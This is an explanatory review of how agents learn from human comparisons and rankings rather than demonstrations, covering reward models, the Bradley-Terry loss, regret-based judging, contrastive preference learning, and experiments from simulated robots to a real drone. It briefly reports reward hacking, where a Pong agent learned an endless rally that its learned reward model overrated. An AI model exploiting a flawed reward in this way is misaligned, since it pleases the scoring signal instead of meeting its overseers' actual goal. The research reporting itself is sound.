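- **How the agent describes situations.** IRL receives informative features chosen by someone who understands the task, such as the speed of a car or whether it bumps into a pedestrian. The ranking method groups the robot's own sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each attempt by how much time the robot spent in each cluster.

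The last two differences are due as much to the algorithms of the time as to the kind of feedback. Five years later, Christiano and colleagues trained agents from comparisons using ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator. The lasting difference is what the person has to provide.

*APRIL* also compares the two approaches directly, and IRL was faster. On the simulated cancer treatment, where the agent sets the drug dose each month for a year, IRL found the optimal policy in its second round, while the ranking method needed about 15 rounds to match it. When the task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill, IRL took seven rounds on average and the ranking method again took about 15. Akrour and colleagues attribute IRL's slower progress with the car to the lack of expert features, so it might have done even better with the features it normally receives.

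A program did the ranking by comparing tumour size and toxicity at the end of the treatment, or how soon the car reached the top. Its rankings contained no errors from misjudgement or fatigue, which if anything favoured the ranking method. The experiment suggests that a good demonstration, where one exists, can replace quite a few rankings. The case for judging behaviour depends on how often a good demonstration is unavailable.

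### Better equipment for demonstrating

Demonstrations are available more often than the difference in bodies would suggest. Zhang and colleagues list helicopter aerobatics among the successes of IRL. A helicopter has no arms or legs, but a skilled pilot can demonstrate the manoeuvres using its controls. A person can demonstrate a task to a robot arm by taking hold of the arm and moving it through the task. Teleoperation, which means controlling a robot from a distance, makes demonstrations possible on any machine with an interface that people can master.

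For robots with a roughly human shape, the person can perform the movement. In *DeepMimic* (2018), Peng, Abbeel and colleagues trained simulated characters to reproduce motion-capture recordings, which track the positions of an actor's body. At each step, the reward depended on how closely the character matched the recording in its pose, joint velocities, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass. The simulated humanoid learned to do backflips this way.

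*DeepMimic* uses a reward that the researchers wrote themselves instead of inferring, so it is not IRL. The formula only measures how far a motion is from a recording, so the researchers could use it for a backflip, a cartwheel or a kick without having to define any of them. The user does not need to be a gymnast, as long as somebody has recorded one.

*MoViC* (2026) describes a system that controls a humanoid robot live from the video of a single ordinary camera, so a person can demonstrate a movement without a special suit or controller. The system reconstructs the person's pose about ten times a second, adapts the movement to the robot's body, and fills in the gaps to give the robot 50 target poses a second. A policy trained on large collections of human motion then makes the robot follow these targets.

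The conversion between bodies, called retargeting, depends on matching their parts. *MoViC* matches each key point on the human body to a part of the robot, and an optimiser adjusts the robot's pose to put the matched parts in suitable places. A humanoid has a part to match each human elbow and knee, but the Hopper has nothing to match a gymnast's arms. No formula determines which of the Hopper's movements corresponds to swinging the arms upwards before take-off.

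### Teaching the Hopper from a video

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Behaviors from a Single Video Demonstration Using Human Feedback*, had people judge how closely a robot's movements matched a demonstration. A person watched two 0.3-second clips, one from a video of a backflip and one of the Hopper robot trying to imitate it, and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions served as the reward. The researchers collected 200 ratings while the robot moved at random and another 150 as it learned.

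They compared the result with an agent trained on the hand-written backflip reward and with one trained on 350 comparisons, using Christiano and colleagues' method. The total reward here is the amount each agent would have earned under the hand-written formula:

| Training signal | Human judgements | Total reward | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | none | 19,860 | 2 |
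| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| Video and similarity ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

One extra backflip is weak evidence that ratings against a video work better than comparisons, especially as OpenAI had used more than twice as many comparisons for its own backflip. The first and last rows are more informative. Both agents did the same number of flips, but the one trained on the formula earned almost six times as much reward, so the formula's total is a poor guide to how many flips a viewer would count.

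The demonstration in this experiment was a video of the Hopper doing a backflip. Gandhi and colleagues made the video by training an agent on the hand-written reward and filming its best run, so someone had to write a reward for a backflip before anyone could demonstrate one.

A second experiment avoided this by using a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip, with 365 ratings. The Hopper also learned a backflip this way, although the only evidence is a series of still frames. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping from the person's body to the robot's is ambiguous, which made the clips harder to rate and the behaviour harder to learn. Even with the video, a person still has to judge what counts as a backflip for a one-legged robot.

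### Learning from bad demonstrations

A video or a motion recording still has to show the behaviour done well. But T-REX, a method that Brown, Goo and colleagues presented in 2019, can learn from poor demonstrations if somebody ranks them. The learner fits a reward model that gives higher total reward to the better-ranked demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise that reward.

Suppose three people steer the toy robot one, two and three metres to the right, respectively. Standard IRL would treat these as three imperfect attempts at the same goal and aim for something like their average. If the learner also knows that three metres is better than two, and two better than one, it can infer that further is better and try for ten. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, T-REX, which learns from rankings like this, often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration it was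 trained on.

This answers the objection that a learner cannot exceed its teacher, but it assumes that whatever made the higher-ranked attempts better will keep improving attempts beyond any that the person ranking them has seen. The main experiments also tested the method under conditions that favoured it, because the demonstrations came from partly trained agents and the researchers ranked the demonstrations by the true score.

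T-REX gets past the demonstrator's limits by adding judgements of the attempts. Once poor attempts are enough to learn from, a person no longer has to supply them, because an untrained agent produces plenty. Judging the agent's attempts instead is close to the method that Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip.

### How much depends on the equipment

For the Hopper's backflip, "cannot be demonstrated" means that demonstrating would take more work than judging. With the right equipment, a person could probably demonstrate it. In the standard version of the Hopper, the policy sets three joint torques 125 times a second, which no person could do by hand in real time. But a simulator can run in slow motion, and an engineer could build a controller with one button for crouching and another for pushing off. Somebody would then have to practise until they could land a flip. The 900 or so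 comparisons behind OpenAI's backflip take about an hour at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

For humanoids, demonstration has become more practical relative to feedback since 2017. Recordings of human movement are plentiful, software exists to transfer them to a humanoid, and a recording captures many details that would take a great many comparisons to convey. Someone who wants a humanoid to do an ordinary backflip should probably start with a recording of one.

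No controller or camera can help a person demonstrate a behaviour if they don't know what to do. Someone with perfect control of one robot in a swarm still would not know which way to turn it. Nor would they know how to demonstrate a movement that no person or robot has yet performed well.

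## How does an agent learn from judgements alone?

An agent can learn from a few hundred judgements because it trains mostly on predictions of what the judge would prefer. Christiano and colleagues set up two neural networks: a policy that controls the robot, and a reward model that takes an observation and an action and outputs a number. Three processes then run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the model predicts.
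2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories and shows them to the judge, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. A supervised learning algorithm, which fits a function to labelled examples, adjusts the reward model to match the judge's answers.

These processes run at the same time. The robot keeps practising while the judge looks at clips, and what it is rewarded for changes as new answers arrive. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, a family of algorithms that other researchers had already used successfully with changing rewards. They also gave the robots a bonus for varying their actions, to keep them exploring.

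The reward model's outputs are meaningless at first, so the judge starts by comparing clips of an untrained robot. In the robotics tasks, these early clips supplied a quarter of all comparisons. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, reaching half its initial value after two million time steps. In the Atari games, the researchers trained the reward model for a while before the policy began to learn from it, because the policy might learn something from a bad early reward that later judgements could not undo.

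A person could in principle judge everything the agent does, without a reward model, but this would take far too long. An Atari run in these experiments lasted 50 million steps at 15 steps per second, or more than 900 hours of play. Contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two clips totalling about 3.4 seconds, so judging the whole run would take around 1,000 hours. At the wage the researchers assumed, that would cost about $7,000, compared with $36 for 5,000 comparisons.

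Kaufmann and colleagues also note two practical advantages of a separate reward model. Researchers can test it on its own, for instance by checking its predictions against answers it was not trained on. The agent can also learn from experience that nobody has judged, because the model can score any step.

### From an answer to a reward

A comparison contains no numbers, so the learner needs an assumption about how rewards lead to answers. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. Christiano and colleagues assume that the judge picks each clip with a probability proportional to $e^{R}$. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

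$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The gap between two clips' total rewards predicts how likely the judge is to choose one over the other, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Ziebart and colleagues' model of an imperfect demonstrator gives the same formula when restricted to a choice between two trajectories.

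A good reward model assigns a high probability to the answers that the judge actually gave. Multiplying these probabilities together and taking the negative logarithm turns this into a quantity to minimise, the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

The sum runs over all the judge's answers. If the judge chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the judge chose the second, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are 0.5. The researchers discarded pairs for which the judge answered "can't tell".

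Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 for the first clip and 0.2 for the second. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the judge does prefer the first clip, and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the judge prefers the second.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. An answer that agrees with the prediction slightly widens the gap between the two sums, and one that disagrees narrows it. The strength of this push equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite answer, which is 0.269 when the answer agrees and 0.731 when it disagrees. A surprising answer therefore changes the reward model almost three times as much as an expected one. A tie pushes the two sums closer together.

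Judges sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is much better, but the formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the probability in the example to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

The adjustment hardly matters when the clips are close, but it matters a lot when they are far apart. With a gap of 10, a wrong answer would produce a loss of about 10 under the plain formula, but only about 3 with the adjustment, which keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 0.05. A single accidental wrong answer therefore does much less damage to the reward model.

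### What the answers leave open

Many reward functions fit the same answers equally well. Adding 5 to the reward for every step, for example, raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes how confident the predictions are but not which policy is best. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the reward model's outputs to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

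Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if every run lasts equally long. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there as fast as possible. If 2 is added to each reward, the agent gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot distinguish these two reward functions if the judge judges by total reward.

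This gives a second reason to remove early endings from the robotics tasks, besides the hint they give about the goal. If a run stops when the robot falls, even a meaningless reward of 1 per step will teach it to stay upright, because it gets no more rewards after falling.

Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem with constants may also be partly why researchers commonly give every run the same length. In their grid worlds, where a run ends at the goal, learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically without a workaround, both with human answers and with simulated ones.

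The answers also don't determine how a clip's total reward is divided among its steps. A three-step clip with a total reward of 1.2 could have a reward of 0.4 at each step, or 1.2 at the first step and 0 at the others. Comparing many clips that share some situations should narrow down the possibilities, but this isn't guaranteed.

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this ambiguity limits most existing methods, because they train a model to rank whole clips and then use it to score single steps. In their method, the model rates only whole clips. The policy learns to imitate the actions in the recorded clips, and each clip is weighted in proportion to $e^{A/\lambda}$, where A is its rating and λ sets how strongly training favours the better clips. Every action in a clip has the same weight, so there is no need to work out which action was responsible for the rating.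 Taranovic and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed earlier ones in simulated manipulation and locomotion. In these tests, a program with access to expert measures of performance compared the clips, so the judgements had none of the inconsistency of human ones.

### Choosing which clips to show

Most pairs of clips teach the reward model very little, because it can already predict the judge's answer. To find more useful pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models instead of one. Each learned from a different random resample of the judge's answers, so their predictions were similar where answers were plentiful and tended to differ elsewhere. The average of their normalised outputs served as the reward.

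The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show the judge and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. It would probably drop a pair if all three gave the first clip a 70 per cent chance of winning, but would probably show the judge the pair if they gave 90, 50 and 20 per cent.

In some tasks, choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most led to worse performance than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and say that the program should ideally choose the question whose answer would be most useful. Disagreement is a poor measure of usefulness because three reward models might disagree most about two unusual ways of falling over, which hardly matters once the robot has learned to stay up.

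In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to correct this by favouring pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty. Judges then spend more time on behaviour that the agent might adopt. The agent also seeks out such behaviour by learning to predict what its actions will do, imagining possible sequences of actions, and giving extra credit to those whose reward or outcome is uncertain.

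On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the method needed less experience on average than the methods Nabail and colleagues compared it with. A program judged each pair using the true reward, so this fairly tests whether better questions speed up learning, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the most informative pairs are also the hardest for a person to judge.

### Which parts of the method matter

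Christiano and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their method one at a time. In these tests, the synthetic oracle answered the questions (700 for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each Atari game), so differences between human judges could not affect the results.

Agents performed poorly when all the comparisons came from the start of training, because the reward model had learned only from the behaviour of an untrained policy. As the policy changed, it reached situations unlike any the judge had seen, where the reward model's predictions were unreliable. An agent that maximises predicted reward will tend to find situations where the prediction is too high.

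In *Pong*, a simple table tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score. It kept the ball going back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. Leike and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, because the reward model gave a higher reward to an endless rally than to winning or losing a point. A judge who was still watching could have corrected this by preferring clips in which the agent scored.

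Many later studies nevertheless use a fixed set of recordings and comparisons, often because letting a robot explore is slow or dangerous. These methods need another way to avoid situations where the reward model is unreliable. Taranovic and colleagues, for example, limit how far the favoured clips may depart from the recorded behaviour as a whole. This guards against endless rallies that appear in none of the recordings, but also makes it harder for the agent to discover new behaviour.

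In another experiment, the oracle gave each clip's exact total reward instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that score. A score contains more information than a comparison, yet comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks. Christiano and colleagues think this was because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

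Since the oracle's scores were exact, this experiment doesn't test how well people give scores. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They report this as an observation and give no figures.

The researchers also tried showing single frames instead of clips in the robotics tasks, but they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. A single frame of the Hopper in mid-air does not show which way it is rotating. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame. Judges needed a while to understand even the shortest clips, and beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range.

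Short clips required about a hundred times as many comparisons as the whole trajectories used by Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time. The tasks were also far more complex.

### Do judges add up reward?

The Bradley-Terry formula requires a number for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards within the clip. This assumes the judge considers what happens in a clip and ignores where it leads. Their instructions to contractors encouraged this: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

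Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge this way. They describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and another in which a car scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first has the higher total reward, because nothing bad has happened yet. They suspect most people would still prefer the second.

Their alternative is that people judge how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour, which they call its regret. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ is

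$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return the agent could still obtain from state s. The formula takes what was possible at the start of the clip and subtracts both what the agent earned and what it can still earn. A clip without mistakes has a regret of 0.

Suppose the toy robot is five steps from a finishing line and loses 1 point per step until it gets there, so $V^*$ is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the line. It loses 2 points and has three steps left, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip, it takes two steps away from the line. It also loses 2 points but has seven steps left, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

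Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a judge who adds up reward would choose between them at random. A judge who compares regret would prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98 per cent.

The same difference arises when judges compare failed backflips and the true reward is 1 for a completed flip and 0 for anything else. A judge who adds up reward would call every pair of failures a tie, but a judge who goes by regret can prefer the attempt that came closer to a flip.

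#### Outcomes and decisions

The two accounts also differ when luck is involved. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. Gambling is worthwhile on average if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. A judge who always prefers the better outcome will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing with either prize, so their answers can never show whether the agent should gamble. A judge who goes by regret evaluates the decision, so with a prize of 11 they would prefer the gamble even in a clip where the agent lost.

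Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of answers based on regret always reveals which policies are best, while answers based on summed reward may not. Part of their proof assumes judges who never make mistakes. If a judge compares summed rewards but makes more mistakes when the totals are close, the frequency of the mistakes shows how large the gap is. The Bradley-Terry method therefore benefits from some human inconsistency.

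#### What people actually do

To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare clips of a delivery agent moving around a grid. The agent earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for running into a sheep, and lost a point or two for each step, depending on the road surface. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions learned by assuming that people judge by regret led to policies that served people's interests better.

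The earlier experiments show some sign of the same thing. Christiano and colleagues found that in *Enduro*, where the score depends on overtaking cars, their contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, despite the instruction to judge only what happened in the clip.

But the regret account assumes that judges can recognise good behaviour, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where people lack expertise. Most people can see roughly which way to go on a map with a marked destination, but someone watching a one-legged robot may not know whether a deep crouch will lead to a good jump or a fall.

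#### What happens if the assumption is wrong

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learning method is based on the assumption that they add up reward. The fitted "reward" for each step then approximates the optimal advantage, which is the step's regret with its sign reversed. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best available action and negative for any other.

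An agent that maximises the sum of these numbers still learns the right behaviour, because the highest possible total is 0 and the agent reaches it only by taking a best action at every step. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that using the optimal advantage as the reward preserves the best policy. It also describes this reward as well shaped, since it penalises a bad move immediately instead of when the consequences arrive. This may help to explain why Christiano and colleagues' method works even if their assumption about judges is wrong. The unknown constant can still cause problems in tasks where a run may end early.

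*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) addresses the mismatch by trying to influence people to judge the way the learner assumes. It notes that summed reward remains attractive because it makes a reward function easier to learn and much research already builds on it. An algorithm that learns a reward by assuming regret has to work out the best possible behaviour again each time its reward estimate changes.

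### Training the policy without a reward model

Hejna and colleagues avoid that cost by not learning a reward at all. Their method relies on a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. In this version, the best policy π* and the optimal advantage A* determine each other:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where α sets the size of the bonus. If judges prefer the clip with the higher total advantage, the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the advantage in the Bradley-Terry formula. Leaving out discounting, the probability that the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2 becomes

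$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \alpha \ln \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t)}}{e^{\sum \alpha \ln \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t)} + e^{\sum \alpha \ln \pi(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)}}$$

When α is 1, each exponential is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in that clip. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the first clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the two in the second 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.30 and 0.06, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is 0.30/0.36, or 83 per cent.

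Training adjusts the policy until these predictions match the judge's answers, which makes the actions in preferred clips more likely and those in rejected clips less likely. The policy needs no trial and error in the simulator. The unknown constant is also no longer a problem, because the probabilities of all the actions in a given situation must add up to 1.

Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six Meta-World tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. They compared it with P-IQL, which first learns a reward model from the same comparisons and then trains a policy on it. With one comparison for every two clips and direct readings of the robot's state, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. When the policies worked from images, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks. Contrastive preference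 learning trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and needed less than a quarter as many parameters.

In these tests, a program chose between clips by estimating their regret, so the judge behaved exactly as the method assumes. Hejna and colleagues also used people's comparisons of clips of two simulated walking robots, the Hopper and the two-legged Walker. The table gives average scores; higher is better. Preference Transformer also learns a reward model, but uses a more elaborate network.

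| Recordings | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium to expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, earlier training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker, medium to expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, earlier training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

The results include a clear win on one set of recordings and a clear loss on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect the loss occurred because one person made those comparisons by following rules planned in advance, which may not reflect regret. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows how much the method depends on the judge behaving as expected.

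The human comparisons were also too few to train the policy directly, so the researchers trained a model to predict which of two clips the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. This model rates whole clips and gives no reward for single steps, but it is still a learned substitute for the human judge. Taranovic and colleagues likewise argue that methods without a reward model struggle when comparisons are scarce.

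Kaufmann and colleagues say that researchers rarely used this kind of direct training for a long time, until they became interested in it again for language models. The best-known example is direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Hejna and colleagues show that it is a special case of their method, in which each clip is a single action and both start from the same situation.

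### Getting by with fewer answers

The researchers behind the 2017 experiments gave different impressions of whether judging still takes too much time. Christiano and colleagues saw little to gain from reducing it further, but Leike and colleagues, writing about the same experiments, said the method would need fewer than the several hundred to several thousand comparisons it used before it suited real-world problems. They can both be right, because a laboratory can spend five hours judging one simulated task, but the owner of a household robot probably wouldn't sit through a thousand comparisons for every chore.

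Letting an agent learn about its body and surroundings beforehand can reduce the number of comparisons it needs. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a network on recordings without rewards or judgements, so that it learns which situations tend to follow from each action. The policy takes a list of a few hundred numbers as an extra input, and different lists make it pursue different goals. The comparisons are then needed only to identify the right list, which is much easier than training a reward model from scratch. A further round of training adjusts the network to the task.

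Yang and colleagues also fitted an ordinary reward model to comparisons of a two-legged robot running and flipping. Its predictions clustered in the middle of the range, and the resulting behaviour was much worse than with the true reward. They report that their method matched or outperformed others with substantially fewer comparisons. However, it needs recordings that cover the relevant behaviour, and those may not exist for a movement that no robot has attempted.

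In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on comparisons from a wide range of tasks. Given a few comparisons from a new task, the network adapts its behaviour without further training. In one version, it receives a single comparison between two complete trajectories. The total amount of judging is similar to before, but most of it happens in advance and benefits every later task. The researchers assume that new tasks resemble those used in training.

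*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no human judgements of the new task. It uses comparisons from earlier tasks to learn what the preferred clips have in common. It then matches pairs of clips from the new task to similar pairs from the earlier ones and copies the judgements across, giving less weight to doubtful matches. Wang and colleagues report that this did as well as or better than methods trained on human judgements of the new task, even in some cases where the robot's body differed between tasks.

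They explain this by pointing out that people want some of the same things from many tasks, such as efficient movements and a stable grip on objects. The approach should work well when a robot that can open a drawer has to learn to open a door, but it is less promising for a goal unlike any earlier one. If all the earlier comparisons favoured hopping forwards, the robot could not learn from them that it should now flip backwards, and a person would have to judge some attempts at the flip.

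## Has this produced behaviours that nobody demonstrated?

People have trained simulated robots to backflip and to wave a leg, and a real drone to fly vertical loops, by judging their attempts, without demonstrating the behaviour. The evidence is mostly videos and pictures of a few trained agents. The carefully measured experiments usually use a program as the judge, so they test the learning algorithm well but are much weaker evidence of whether people can set goals this way.

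### Two small tasks

The earliest results come from Akrour and colleagues in 2012, with the car on a hill and the simulated cancer treatment. The policies were very small neural networks that took in two numbers (the car's position and speed, or the tumour's size and the drug's toxicity) and put out one, the acceleration or the dose. They also tried CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, which did not catch up with their method on either task within the number of attempts they allowed, so modelling the judge's preferences was much more efficient than a general search.

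But the experiment could not show that people can teach a behaviour they are unable to demonstrate. A program did the ranking, an expert could have demonstrated both tasks, and both goals could be written in one line of code. Akrour and colleagues did not study the effect of ranking errors or any large robotics problem, leaving both for later work.

### Simulated robots with a withheld score

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human judges and harder tasks. For each of eight simulated robotics tasks, they trained an agent on 700 human comparisons. They compared it with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a program that knew the true reward, and with an agent trained directly on that reward.

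With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, although progress was less steady. With 1,400 answers from the program, it did slightly better than the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave better guidance because it assigned positive values to whatever usually comes before a high reward. Human answers were typically only slightly less effective than the program's, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient.

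The exception was the Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did significantly better than the program. The researchers told the contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to compare speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. So human judges can improve on a reward function even when success is measured by that same function. But here the useful idea came from the researchers, and the result comes from a single run.

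The other human results are also single runs. For two of the eight tasks, an arm that reaches for a dot and a running robot called the Cheetah, one of the researchers judged the behaviour rather than a contractor, because time was short. Progress on the ordinary Hopper task was uneven because one contractor did not keep to the usual schedule.

Nobody demonstrated these movements to the agents. Agents that learn by trial and error from a written reward don't need demonstrations either, so the new part is getting the goal from people's answers.

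### Atari games

The results were more mixed for the seven Atari games, for which Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. When a program made the comparisons instead, the agents did nearly as well in *BeamRider* and *Pong* as agents trained on the game's score, after only 3,300 comparisons. In *Seaquest* and *Qbert* they eventually reached a similar level but learned more slowly. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* they never matched the agents trained on the score, though they improved a great deal and often got past the first level of *Space Invaders*.

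Training on human answers usually worked about as well as training on the same number of answers from the program, or slightly worse. It often worked about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer answers from the program, so 5,500 human comparisons would be about as useful as 3,300 perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the human answers may have been less useful because people made errors, different contractors judged the same run by different standards, and contractors worked at uneven rates, so that many answers covered a narrow range of the agent's behaviour.

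The clearest failure was *Qbert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. With human judges, the agent never learned to beat the first level. When the program judged the clips instead, the agent eventually performed nearly as well as it did when trained on the game's score. The algorithm could therefore learn the game, and the problem was probably the human judgements. The researchers suspect that short clips of *Qbert* are confusing to watch.

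In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent trained on human judgements outperformed A3C, a standard algorithm that learned from the game's score. An agent that presses buttons at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The human-trained agent did better because the contractors judging it favoured any progress towards overtaking. It only roughly matched DQN, another standard algorithm that learned from the score, so the judges made up for A3C's poor exploration but did not teach anything that the score could not.

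OpenAI described the performance of some of its agents as "sometimes superhuman", which would mean that the method had produced play most people could not demonstrate. But the paper compares the agents with agents trained on the game's score, not with human players, so it does not directly measure this. People can play these games to some standard, and the contractors had to play each game for five minutes before they judged it.

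### Behaviours with no score

The more relevant results are the three behaviours for which Christiano and colleagues had no score at all:

- **The Hopper's backflip** took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of judging, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. It learned to do the flips consistently.
- **The Half-Cheetah on one leg** took 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. This robot normally runs on two legs, and it learned to move forward while standing on one.
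- **Keeping level with traffic in *Enduro*** took about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. The agent stayed almost exactly even with other cars for much of the time, but changes in the background threw it off.

The researchers judged all three behaviours themselves and published only videos of them. For the backflip, that may be the best evidence available, but the other two would have been easy to measure. A program could have counted how many cars the agent passed, or how often the Half-Cheetah put a second foot down. The paper also doesn't report how many times the researchers tried to train each behaviour, so a reader can't tell how reliably the method works.

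Anyone who can play *Enduro* could demonstrate driving alongside another car, but the two robot behaviours would be much harder to demonstrate.

Later work taught the backflip with far fewer human judgements. *PEBBLE* (2021) reports a Hopper backflip learned from 50 human comparisons. The agent first explores without any judgements, earning reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so the first clips a person sees are more varied than the twitching of an untrained robot. Each time the reward model changes, the method also recalculates the rewards for the agent's old experience instead of discarding it.

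With the same method, people used 200 comparisons to teach a simulated four-legged robot to wave a front leg. They could also make it wave a different leg or spin in the opposite direction. These variations are good evidence that people's answers determined what the robot learned. A single trick might be something the robot's body does easily, but that can't explain why the same robot turns left for one set of answers and right for another. The evidence for these behaviours is again a collection of videos.

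*PEBBLE* also describes a case in which the built-in reward was flawed. The Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked more naturally, using both legs.

### Acrobatics with a real drone

The robots described so far were all simulated. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation and then flew them on a real 220-gram drone. The main task was the power loop, in which the drone flies continuous vertical circles.

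The researchers first wrote a reward for it. This reward paid the drone for speed along a target circle and penalised it for leaving the plane of the circle or for issuing jerky commands. They used it in two ways, to train one set of agents directly and to let a program judge clips for the others. The table gives the best average reward that each method reached, over three runs:

| Method | Source of the goal | Reward |
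|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | hand-written reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 |
| Preference PPO, the earlier method | 1,000 answers from a program | 238.9 ± 157.5 |
| REC, the new method | 1,000 answers from a program | 382.4 ± 80.8 |

REC predicts a range for each reward instead of a single number. It also adds a bonus to the drone's reward for behaviour on which its five reward networks disagree, and restarts the worst of those networks before each round of reward training. REC reached 88.4 per cent of the reward earned with the hand-written formula, compared with 55.2 per cent for the earlier method. Both percentages come from tests in which a program gave the feedback, which the paper's abstract does not mention.

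Results also varied greatly between runs. Many agents never got beyond the first half-flip, and Merk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show statistical significance across all conditions. When they added only the first two of their three changes to the earlier method, the reward was 153.9, lower than the earlier method's result. With three runs each, it is hard to say how much any single change contributed.

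Merk and colleagues then replaced the program with one human judge, who gave 1,000 usable answers and said "I can't tell" for another 64 pairs. Training and judging together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The judge also chose which version of the policy to keep, because there was no score to rank them by. The resulting policy flew power loops on the real drone without further training. The researchers used another 1,000 human comparisons to teach a vertical figure of eight, for which they had not written a reward.

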